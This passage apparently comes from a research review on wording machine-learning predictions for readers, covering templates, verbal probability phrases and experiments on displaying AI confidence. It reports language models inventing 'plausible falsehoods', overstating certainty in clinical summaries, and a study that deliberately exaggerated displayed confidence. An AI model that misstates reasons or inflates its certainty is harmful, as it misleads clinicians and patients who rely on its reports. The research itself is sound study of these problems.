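A template always produces the same words from the same inputs, so experts can review every possible sentence in advance. If software fills the slots directly from the model, the numbers and the direction of each reason will match the model's output. In experiments, templates also prevent accidental differences in wording, which is why Zukerman and Maruf avoided language models.

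Templates fail mostly in cases their designers didn't anticipate. The "even though" slot would be empty for Patient A, so the template needs a version without it. For Patient B, the sentence sounds as if the reasons for pneumonia clearly outweighed the reasons against it, when the probability is only 57%. A template also can't correct a bad attribution.

Having people fill in the slots doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Zukerman and Maruf's main example, the AI predicts heart disease for a 76-year-old woman "even though" she has optimal blood pressure. But their decision tree doesn't use blood pressure for someone her age with high triglycerides. The researchers added some features by hand to keep the explanations similar in length, and blood pressure seems to be one of them. A reader would wrongly conclude that the AI had weighed her blood pressure against the other findings.

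Language models write more natural text and can connect the reasons into a story, but they can get the reasons wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three most important features for each of 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. Each feature came with its SHAP score, a common form of Shapley value. The models almost always stated the predicted probability correctly. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the direction of each feature's effect right 99% of the time, but the worst, GPT-4o mini, did so only 71% of the time.

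Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods", which sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In one dataset, having one to five years' work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. When the classifier predicted that a student would fail even though all three features were in the student's favour, some models' explanations cited invented past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

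Such errors are most likely when the classifier's behaviour is surprising, which is when people most need an accurate explanation. The correct probability beside them may make the rest of the text more convincing. The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, more women than men had one to five years' experience, and GPT-4o mini correctly described the effect of the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

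Developers can check generated text before anyone reads it. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts the claims about each feature so that software can compare them with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a step that returns any errors in a feature's rank, direction or value to the writing model for correction. These checks depend on accurate extraction, and *Explingo* (2024) reports that even comparative words such as "larger" can confuse an automatic grader. The checks also can't verify background assumptions that the writing model adds, because the table doesn't contain them.

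For a classifier with a few known inputs, a template with optional clauses is therefore the safer way to state the outcome, the probability and the reasons. A language model would be more useful for answering questions the designer didn't anticipate, such as how a patient's asthma affects the result. But the attribution table can't confirm those answers either, so they need to come from the developers' records of what they tested and left out.

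## Do the words match the probability?

A template that puts predictions into words needs a rule for choosing among *verbal probabilities*, phrases such as "more likely than not", "likely" and "very likely" that express how likely something is. The rule fails if readers attach a different probability to a phrase than the designer did. If a language model writes the text, it can also pick a phrase that doesn't match the probability behind the prediction.

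### What readers think "very likely" means

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research to list the average probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, with about 336 ratings per phrase. The averages were 66% for "likely", 85% for "very likely" and 92% for "almost certain".

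The meaning of a phrase also depends on what it describes. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people assume a higher probability when the event is common or serious. People judged "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. A hospital that uses one phrase for 20% across all diagnoses would therefore convey a higher probability for the serious ones.

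Publishing an official definition of a probability phrase helps less than you might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its phrases a numerical range. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers follow these definitions. In the study, 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the panel intended. One group saw only the words, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time.

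| Phrase and the panel's meaning | Whole range inside the definition: words only | With the table | Whole range outside it: words only | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| More likely than not (over 50%) | 40.0% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% | 18.5% | 16.4% |
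| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

The "inside" columns use a strict test. Someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% would fail it, although most of that range is correct. The "outside" columns show more serious errors, which were towards the middle of the scale. Without the table, about a third of people put even their highest estimate for "very likely" below 90%, and half put even their lowest estimate for "very unlikely" above 10%.

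The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of the negative phrases, and three became confusing double negatives, such as "it is very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue". The confusion probably doesn't explain much, because people gave similar answers for different sentences with the same phrase.

The result also holds outside Illinois. In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). According to a summary from Fordham University, readers typically took "very likely" to mean around 70%, well below the 85% average that Duan and colleagues compiled. Readers' opinions about climate change may explain some of this difference, so the exact figures may not apply to medicine.

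### Printing the number beside the word

Readers understand a probability phrase better when the sentence includes its numerical definition, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the format that Budescu (2016) described in a note to the climate panel. In the multinational study, this format doubled the share of people who interpreted the most extreme phrases as the panel intended.

The position of the number matters. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier online experiment by Budescu's group in which readers who had a link to the definitions opened it only one time in eight. These readers' interpretations matched the panel's 27% of the time, compared with 40% for readers who saw the numbers in brackets.

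Wintle and colleagues then tested four formats on 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, using eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants saw the phrase alone, a link to a table of definitions, a range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, or the range in brackets. They gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant, and the researchers measured how far this range $(L_1, U_1)$ overlapped with the official one $(L_2, U_2)$:

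$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

A reader who answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5% to 20%, would score 10/19, or 53%. The average score was 32% with the phrase alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The link and the mouse-over range did not substantially improve scores. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the mouse-over feature, so the researchers added instructions to the main survey.

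Participants in the brackets group could see the right answer on the screen when they responded, so 66% is less impressive than it sounds. Many of them still adjusted the official range to suit their own sense of the word. The experiment measured how people interpreted the words, so it can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision.

Both organisations printed ranges because their experts rarely have an exact probability. A classifier outputs one, so Patient A's report can say "pneumonia is very likely (95%)". The experiments did not test single figures beside the phrase, but a range would discard information. On the climate panel's scale, "likely" covers everything above 66%, and "about as likely as not" runs from 33% to 66%. Patient B, at 57%, would get the same phrase and range as a patient at 40%, for whom the model predicts the opposite outcome.

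Designers can also define probability phrases by the way readers already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a scale this way and found that it communicated uncertainty better than the climate panel's scale.

One way to build such a scale is to ask each person for the lowest, best and highest probability a phrase could mean. The fit between the phrase and a probability is 0 at the lowest value, rises in a straight line to 1 at the best estimate and falls in a straight line to 0 at the highest. Suppose the average answers are 55%, 65% and 80% for "likely", and 70%, 85% and 95% for "very likely". Both phrases have a fit of one third at 75%, so the wording should change there. This example averages the answers, but the actual method averages everyone's curves and then finds where they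 cross. A hospital could do this with a short questionnaire for its own doctors.

### "A small chance" and "doubtful"

Two phrases can describe the same probability but point the reader in opposite directions. "There is a small chance of pneumonia" and "pneumonia is doubtful" could both describe a probability of 20%. Psychologists call this property *directionality*, and you can test for it by adding "because". "There is a small chance of pneumonia, because..." naturally continues with a reason for the diagnosis, such as low oxygen, while "Pneumonia is doubtful, because..." continues with a reason against it, such as a clear X-ray. A doctor may therefore investigate pneumonia after reading the first phrase but look for something else after reading the second.

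Patient B's predicted probability of pneumonia is 57%, so "there is a fair chance of pneumonia" and "pneumonia is far from certain" are both true. A language model that alternates between them for variety would give doctors different hints about patients with identical predictions. Experiments that ask people to translate phrases into numbers can't detect this problem, because someone could assign 20% to both "a small chance" and "doubtful" and still act differently on each.

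It is therefore safer to use one fixed phrase for each range of probabilities than to vary the wording. Numbers are less directional, but the words around them can still draw attention to one outcome, as "only 57%" and "as high as 57%" do. Stating a "43% chance that this is not pneumonia" instead of a 57% chance that it is also draws attention to the other outcome.

### Words, numbers or both

Much of the case for using words is that they are vague. People rarely have a precise probability in mind, and a vague phrase lets them express a rough judgement without inventing a figure. A single phrase can also cover the differing estimates of experts who disagree. These advantages matter little for a classifier that has already calculated 57%. The versions in an ensemble can still disagree, but "possible" would hide that as much as their average does, so the text would need to state each version's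 figure.

Numbers are easier to compare than words, and a hospital can check them against what happened to its patients. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people tend to prefer words when they speak and numbers when they listen. They also warn that a machine's numbers can seem more precise than they are, and that readers who struggle with numbers may misinterpret them. Rounding helps avoid false precision, because people treat multiples of five as approximate. When few test cases support a figure of 57%, it would be more honest to say "about 55%" or "about 60%".

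Giving both a word and a number seems the best default. The number limits how loosely readers can interpret the word, and the word helps people who find a percentage alone hard to judge. Budescu and colleagues favoured this combination partly because people prefer different formats. Using a word without a number makes sense mainly when no reliable number exists.

### From silence to hedging

Early chatbots rarely expressed how certain they were. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude-2, 284 multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When asked to include such expressions, the models used confident ones more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The doubtful answers were wrong 68% of the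 time, so the wording carried some information.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters preferred answers that expressed no uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a test published in March 2025, in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Models will hedge when instructed to, which leaves the problem of whether "likely" from a language model means anything in particular.

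### How to score a language model's hedge

A hedge is *faithful* if it matches how sure the model is. Researchers usually estimate that from consistency. Suppose a model writes "the treaty was likely signed in 1842". Software asks the same question $K$ more times, and a second language model checks whether each new answer contradicts the sentence. The model's internal confidence in the sentence is the share that do not:

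$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{K}$$

If a model answers the same question 20 more times and 7 of the answers give a different year, its confidence in the original answer is 65%. People on average take "likely" to mean 66%, so "likely signed in 1842" matches that confidence. "Definitely signed in 1842" would overstate it, even if the date were right.

Faithfulness is how well a model's words match its internal confidence. It differs from calibration, which compares confidence with the share of correct answers. A model that gives the same wrong year all 20 times it is asked has an internal confidence of 100%, so "definitely" would be a faithful description of that confidence.

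Comparing a model's hedges with people's interpretations might miss a consistent vocabulary of the model's own. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, readers could learn to interpret the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they averaged the internal confidence of all sentences containing the same phrase, then used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the phrase again.

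For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average within one set of questions and by 26 points on a different set. A user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" signals in one subject could be badly misled by it in another. Gemini-3.1-Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all had similar average confidence. When phrases differ so little, the confidence behind each one is easy to predict, but the reader learns almost nothing from the choice of phrase.

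Most models' phrases seemed to rank in much the same order from one subject to another. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as a phrase, and when they removed it, the agreement often dropped sharply. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The consistency in these two models came mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A reader could treat a hedge as a weak warning, but could infer little from whether it was "probably" or "possibly".

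### Does "very likely" mean 36%?

Duan and colleagues compared the probabilities people assign to phrases like "very likely" with values fitted to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People's average for that phrase was 85%, and GPT-4o's value was 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% and 68%.

The comparison sounds as if someone had asked GPT-4o what the phrases mean, but the values come from its record. The researchers had it answer questions with verbal probabilities, then searched for the value $c$ of each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For an answer with a single phrase, they minimised

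$$-z \log c - (1 - z) \log (1 - c)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many answers with the same phrase, this is smallest when $c$ equals the share that were right. (The full method also pulls phrases with similar spelling towards each other.)

The individual values deserve little weight. They come from one set of science questions, and the value for "likely" is 0%, which taken literally means that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, 35.5%, perhaps because the fit had few examples of them.

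Duan and colleagues report a broader, more convincing result. On a set of school mathematics problems, the meanings people give the phrases separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Fitted values raised the score to about 0.6. Readers who interpret a model's hedges as they would a person's can therefore be misled, though the size of the mismatch for any one phrase is uncertain.

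### Training with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to report their confidence more faithfully, first in numbers and later in words. In the first stage, the model answers a question several times and gives each sentence a confidence score. Software compares each score with the model's internal confidence, estimated from how consistent its answers are, and training makes the more faithful answers more likely.

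"Metacognitive" refers to an extra step in which the model predicts how faithful its own scores are. If $F_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of sentences whose scores were close enough and $F_{\text{predicted}}$ is the model's guess at that share, the quality of the guess is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its reward by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of four scores were close enough, so $F_{\text{actual}}$ is 0.75. Guessing 0.75 would double that part of the model's reward, while guessing 0.25 would multiply it by 1.75.

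Another language model then turns the scores into words. It receives the answer and a list of suitable hedges for each sentence's score, and edits the text to include them. The researchers tested the results on ten sets of questions, using a faithfulness score from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After conversion into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
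| Llama3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70, although both had a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful. After training, the two small models were more faithful than these much larger ones, but not more accurate. The trained Llama3.1-8B answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5. GPT-5 would still be the better choice for getting the right answer, though the smaller model's hedges might be more useful for deciding when to check.

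Converting the probabilities into words barely reduced faithfulness. This is encouraging for classifiers, which already produce a probability and only need it put into words. A language model can apparently choose suitable words for a probability if it receives both the number and the permitted phrases.

### How summaries lose the doubt

Language models do much worse when they have to preserve hedges that someone else wrote. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents and used software to identify 9,184 findings in them. Each finding had a phrase that indicated its status, and they sorted these phrases into five levels: definitely absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("cannot exclude"), unclear ("indeterminate") and still to be checked ("rule out").

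Three models, GPT-oss-120b, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then rewrote the documents. One task was a summary for the next clinician, and the other was a plain-language version for the patient. Some prompts gave only the task, and others also told the model to preserve uncertain statements. Among the findings that were still in the rewritten text, the results across the three models were:

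| Task and prompt | Original level kept | Phrase removed, finding stated as definite |
|---|---|---|
| Patient version, task only | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Clinician summary, task only | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |

Almost all the changes made findings sound more certain. With the basic prompts, the models made a finding more uncertain than the original in only about 1% to 2% of cases. Many findings also disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 33% of the findings in the patient version, and 34% of those kept their original level of certainty, so only about 11% of all findings reached the patient with that level unchanged. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, but a patient who reads "you have pneumonia" cannot know that the original was "possible pneumonia".

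The models' failures did not usually come from misunderstanding the phrases. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash directly to classify 500 of the phrases, it chose the right level 78% of the time. It had the most difficulty distinguishing "possible" from neighbouring levels.

The headline figures are less precise than they look. About 35% of the findings in the collection were definite negatives, such as "no fracture", so the percentages measure more than the loss of doubt. Two reviewers checked a sample and judged 82% of the software's extractions correct. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers have not yet tested whether the changes affect what clinicians do.

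### When a language model rewrites a classifier's output

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's report for Patient B includes the sentence "pneumonia is slightly more likely than not (57%)". One language model puts this in a discharge summary, and a second language model turns the summary into a letter for the patient. If each step kept the original level of uncertainty 63% of the time, the best rate in the benchmark, and errors were independent, the letter would have the right level about 40% of the time. If each step kept it 45% of the time, the letter would have the right level 20% of the time.

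These numbers are only illustrative, because the benchmark measured phrases rather than percentages. Models may preserve percentages better, since the ones Van den Bulck and colleagues tested almost always got them right. But those models worked in a single step from structured data, and a model asked to simplify a summary for a patient may drop a percentage as readily as a hedge.

A template is the safer choice here too. The hospital stores the prediction and its probability as data, and the template inserts the sentence with both after the language model has written the rest. Every later document should use the stored data instead of an earlier summary, so that errors can't accumulate. If the model must write the sentence itself, it should receive both the number and the permitted phrase, as in Liu and colleagues' conversion step.

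Checking the text is much easier than scoring a chatbot's hedges, because the classifier's probability is already known and nobody has to estimate it from repeated answers. Software can confirm that the number is present, that the phrase beside it is the approved one for 57%, and that the text doesn't state the diagnosis as a fact anywhere else. It should also search for hedges the language model added. If "I think" appears in Patient A's letter, the reader will assume the doubt is about the pneumonia, when it may only be the model's usual wording.

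## Does stating the model's confidence improve decisions?

Experiments suggest that showing an AI's confidence can change how much people rely on the AI without making them more accurate. These experiments compared people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw its confidence. The comparison is needed because a doctor can understand "57%" and still make the same decision as they would without it. Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment couldn't measure the effect of the confidence score because everyone with AI help saw it.

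### People follow the number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw information from a machine-learning model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned them five cents, and a wrong one cost them two.

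Half the participants saw the model's confidence as a count, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated. They took equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so hard cases were more common than in ordinary use. The model was right on 75% of these cases, compared with 65% for people on their own.

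Without the confidence figure, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With it, they switched more often when confidence was above 80% and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, though they measured reliance. The effect appeared even when participants had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

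Showing the confidence figure, however, did not significantly change participants' final accuracy. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

Nine more people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence figure. They switched about as often for uncertain predictions as for confident ones. This fits Cau and colleagues' later finding that people can hardly tell from an explanation when an AI is uncertain.

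### Why following the number did not help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people struggled with the same cases as the model. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so their own answers were no better than the model's even when it was uncertain. When it was confident, they already agreed with it most of the time.

Suppose that, at a given confidence level, the model is right in a share $p$ of cases and the person in a share $h$. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the person keeps their own answer in a share $k$ of the disagreements, whoever is right, then

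$$\text{final accuracy} = p + k(h - p)$$

Keeping one's own answer therefore helps only when $h$ is greater than $p$. In the 2020 experiment, $h$ was smaller than $p$ at every confidence level, so people who had only the confidence figure to go on would have done best by always accepting the model's answer, which they could have done without the figure.

Whether stating the model's confidence improves decisions can depend heavily on which cases people get wrong. Two hypothetical doctors each see 100 patients for whom the model's confidence is 95% and 100 for whom it is 57%. Both accept the model's answer at 95% and use their own at 57%.

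| | Right at 95% confidence | Right at 57% confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 76% | |
| Dr Adams | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Dr Baker | 65 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 67.5% | 82.5% |

Dr Adams and Dr Baker are equally accurate overall and respond to the model's stated confidence in the same way. Dr Adams ends up less accurate than the model alone because she has difficulty with the same patients the model tends to get wrong. Dr Baker ends up more accurate than the model alone because he is good at those cases.

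Within a confidence level, it also matters how much the doctor's errors overlap with the model's. Suppose a third doctor is right on 57 of the 100 uncertain cases, the same as the model. If both are wrong about the same 43 patients, the doctor can't correct any of the model's errors. If their errors are independent, the doctor is right about roughly 25 of the model's 43 errors, but is also wrong about roughly 25 patients whom the model gets right. To improve on the model, the doctor has to tell these two groups apart, and the confidence figure can't help because it is 57% for both.

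To give some participants knowledge that the model lacked, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version without marital status, the most important attribute, and told these participants that they had this extra information. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model or how much they benefited from seeing its confidence. But the second version was almost as accurate as the first in ordinary testing (83% against 84%), so the extra attribute probably gave people little to correct. A doctor who can examine the patient may have a larger advantage over a model.

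### When the person is unsure and the model is sure

A prediction made with 65% confidence can help someone who has no idea of the answer, but not someone who already knows it. *Why not both?* (2025), which appeared as a preprint in 2023, therefore varied the person's confidence as well as the model's. It used the same census data, with the income threshold adjusted to $100,000 for inflation. The methods section reports 112 participants from Mechanical Turk, although the abstract gives 120.

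The researchers chose cases on which people tended to feel sure or unsure, and on which the model's confidence was either above 80% or below 65%. Each participant judged four cases of each combination, first alone and then with the model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, a third also saw the model's record for each income category, and a fourth saw all of this plus explanations based on SHAP scores.

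| Participant | Model | Change in accuracy after seeing the help |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Sure | Significant gain in three of the four groups |
| Unsure | Unsure | Significant gain only in the group with confidence and the model's record |
| Sure | Unsure | Almost none |
| Sure | Sure | Slight fall, significant only in the group with explanations |

The gain appeared in cases where the model was likely to be right and the person was not, as the formula predicts. But one of the three groups that improved saw only the prediction, without the model's confidence, so the confidence figure can't explain that group's improvement. Those participants may have accepted advice when they were unsure, and in these cases the advice was usually good.

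*Why not both?* concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. Part of the evidence is that final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only predictions. However, the groups that saw the model's record or explanations were already more accurate before they received any help, and the prediction-only group improved most from first to final answer. The results are therefore better evidence about when AI advice helps than about whether a confidence figure adds to it.

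Stating the model's confidence did affect how much people thought they relied on the model. People shown the prediction and confidence, with no further information, rated their reliance about 19% higher when the model was confident. Among people shown only the prediction, ratings hardly varied with the model's confidence.

The model's record for each income category influenced participants more than it should have. The record was the model's *recall*, the share of people in a category whom the model identifies. Recall was 91% for people earning less than $100,000 and much lower for people earning more. When participants were unsure and the model was sure, those who saw the record switched to the model's prediction in 89% of cases where it was "less than $100,000" and 41% where it was "more than $100,000". Without the record, the rates were 60% and 57%.

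The paper treats this as a sensible response to the model's error rates, but recall doesn't measure how often a prediction is right. A test that finds only half of all pneumonia cases has a recall of 50%, yet it could be right every time it reports pneumonia, in which case a doctor would be wrong to discount its positive results because of the low recall. Participants who saw the record were right in 58% of the cases where they switched, compared with 67% for those who saw confidence alone. The paper didn't test this difference statistically, but the result gives designers a reason to show how often each prediction is right instead of showing recall.

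Confidence figures also did little to help people understand the model. Participants later had to name the most influential feature for a particular person. Of those who had seen explanations, 64% answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did.

### Confidence and track record

Users often see more than one sign of how good a model is, such as its documented accuracy, its stated confidence in each case and how often it turns out to be right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) varied all three. Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each made 40 predictions with a model's help, in two rounds of 20.

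Each participant worked with one of eight versions of the model, which differed in confidence level, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. Before participants had observed the model's accuracy for themselves, confidence and stated accuracy had these effects, according to the supplement that Rechkemmer and Yin published:

| Measure | Effect of confidence | Effect of stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
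| Belief that the prediction is right | 0.111 (p < .001) | 0.016 (p < .001) |
| Agreement with the model | 0.003 (p = .160) | 0.007 (p = .035) |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.005 (p = .080) | 0.008 (p = .032) |
| Self-reported trust | 0.000 (p = .973) | 0.035 (p < .001) |

On a scale from 0 to 1, most of the effects are tiny, except for the effect of confidence on belief. People accepted that a confident model was more likely to be right, but this had no reliable effect on whether they followed its predictions. Once they had seen the model at work, its observed accuracy had a larger effect than its confidence on every outcome except belief.

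Rechkemmer and Yin consider the strong influence of observed accuracy potentially irrational, because that accuracy was based on so few cases. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run can easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 cases right, so a doctor who sees it fail seven times in 20 might abandon a good model.

The 2020 experiment did find that confidence affected reliance, possibly because each person saw confidence vary from case to case and could compare a "9 out of 10" with a "6 out of 10". Rechkemmer and Yin instead compared people who worked with more confident models against people who worked with less confident ones.

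### When the confidence is misleading

Showing the model's confidence can also make decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people on Mechanical Turk identified objects in 192 images blurred by digital noise. The AI was one of three versions of VGG-19, an image classifier, with accuracy well below, about equal to or above that of humans. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer, highlighted in green. Others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded from white to dark green according to the AI's confidence.

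With the best classifier, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, and with the middle one it made no significant difference. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and about 75% with the worst. People who saw the shading also switched answers less often with the best classifier and more often with the other two.

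Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused the harm, because the least accurate classifier also had the largest calibration error, but they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shading also showed the AI's alternative answers, which might by itself have tempted people to choose them. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis as described adjusts for the noise in the images but not for differences between participants, so the p-values make these small effects look more certain than they are.

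*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports another experiment, which changed calibration more directly. In it, 130 people monitored an image classifier that was either better calibrated or highly confident whether or not it was right. They performed better with the first.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In the study, 184 participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

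| | "Calibrated" advice | "Miscalibrated" advice |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | Right advice with high confidence, or wrong advice with low confidence | Wrong advice with high confidence, or right advice with low confidence |
| Number of puzzles | 8 | 7 |
| Gain in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

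Automation bias is the ratio of how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is the ratio of how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice to how often they accepted it, so a value above 1 means rejection was more common. These biases concern the same situations as RSR and RAIR. The high value for conservatism means that when right advice had a low-confidence label, most people with a wrong answer rejected it.

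Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They would count every confident error as miscalibrated, although even a well-calibrated model makes some. Their experiment compares labels that always point towards the right decision with labels that always point away from it, and both are more extreme than anything a real classifier would produce. The 18-point difference therefore measures how strongly people respond to labels, rather than what a hospital would gain by recalibrating its model.

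People's strong response to the label is still worrying, because the label was almost worthless as a guide. Over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, it pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatch, because they rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation for the rejected advice is that people believed the low-confidence label.

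Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. There was also no group without labels, so we don't know whether any label was better than none.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people make too little use of good advice, a designer could compensate by overstating the advice's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first collected responses from 246 people in the United States on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes from census data. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale between two options, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. About half the time, they did not move it.

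The researchers trained small neural networks to predict these reactions, then searched for the distortion of the advice that would make people's final answers most accurate. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed probability is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises and $\beta$ sets a minimum. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, chosen here for illustration, Patient A's probability of pneumonia would rise from 95% to 99%, and Patient B's from 57% to 91%.

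Vodrahalli and colleagues then gave either the original or the exaggerated advice to new participants, 50 per task in the United States and 50 for each of two tasks in the United Kingdom. In the British groups, final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = .009).

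The experiments in which misleading confidence did harm distorted it in a different way, so this result does not necessarily contradict them. Exaggeration preserves the ranking of advice by confidence, so the most reliable advice still looks the most reliable. Fregosi and colleagues destroyed that ranking by labelling wrong answers with high confidence and right ones with low confidence.

Exaggeration can also improve accuracy without making anyone better at recognising good advice. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while people in the first round were right on 64% to 73% before they saw any. When $p$ is greater than $h$ in the formula for final accuracy, anything that lowers $k$ makes people more accurate. The benefit was indeed larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was best. The same exaggeration would harm an expert who was more accurate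 than the advice, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. The advice they presented as a model's output was also the average of earlier participants' answers.

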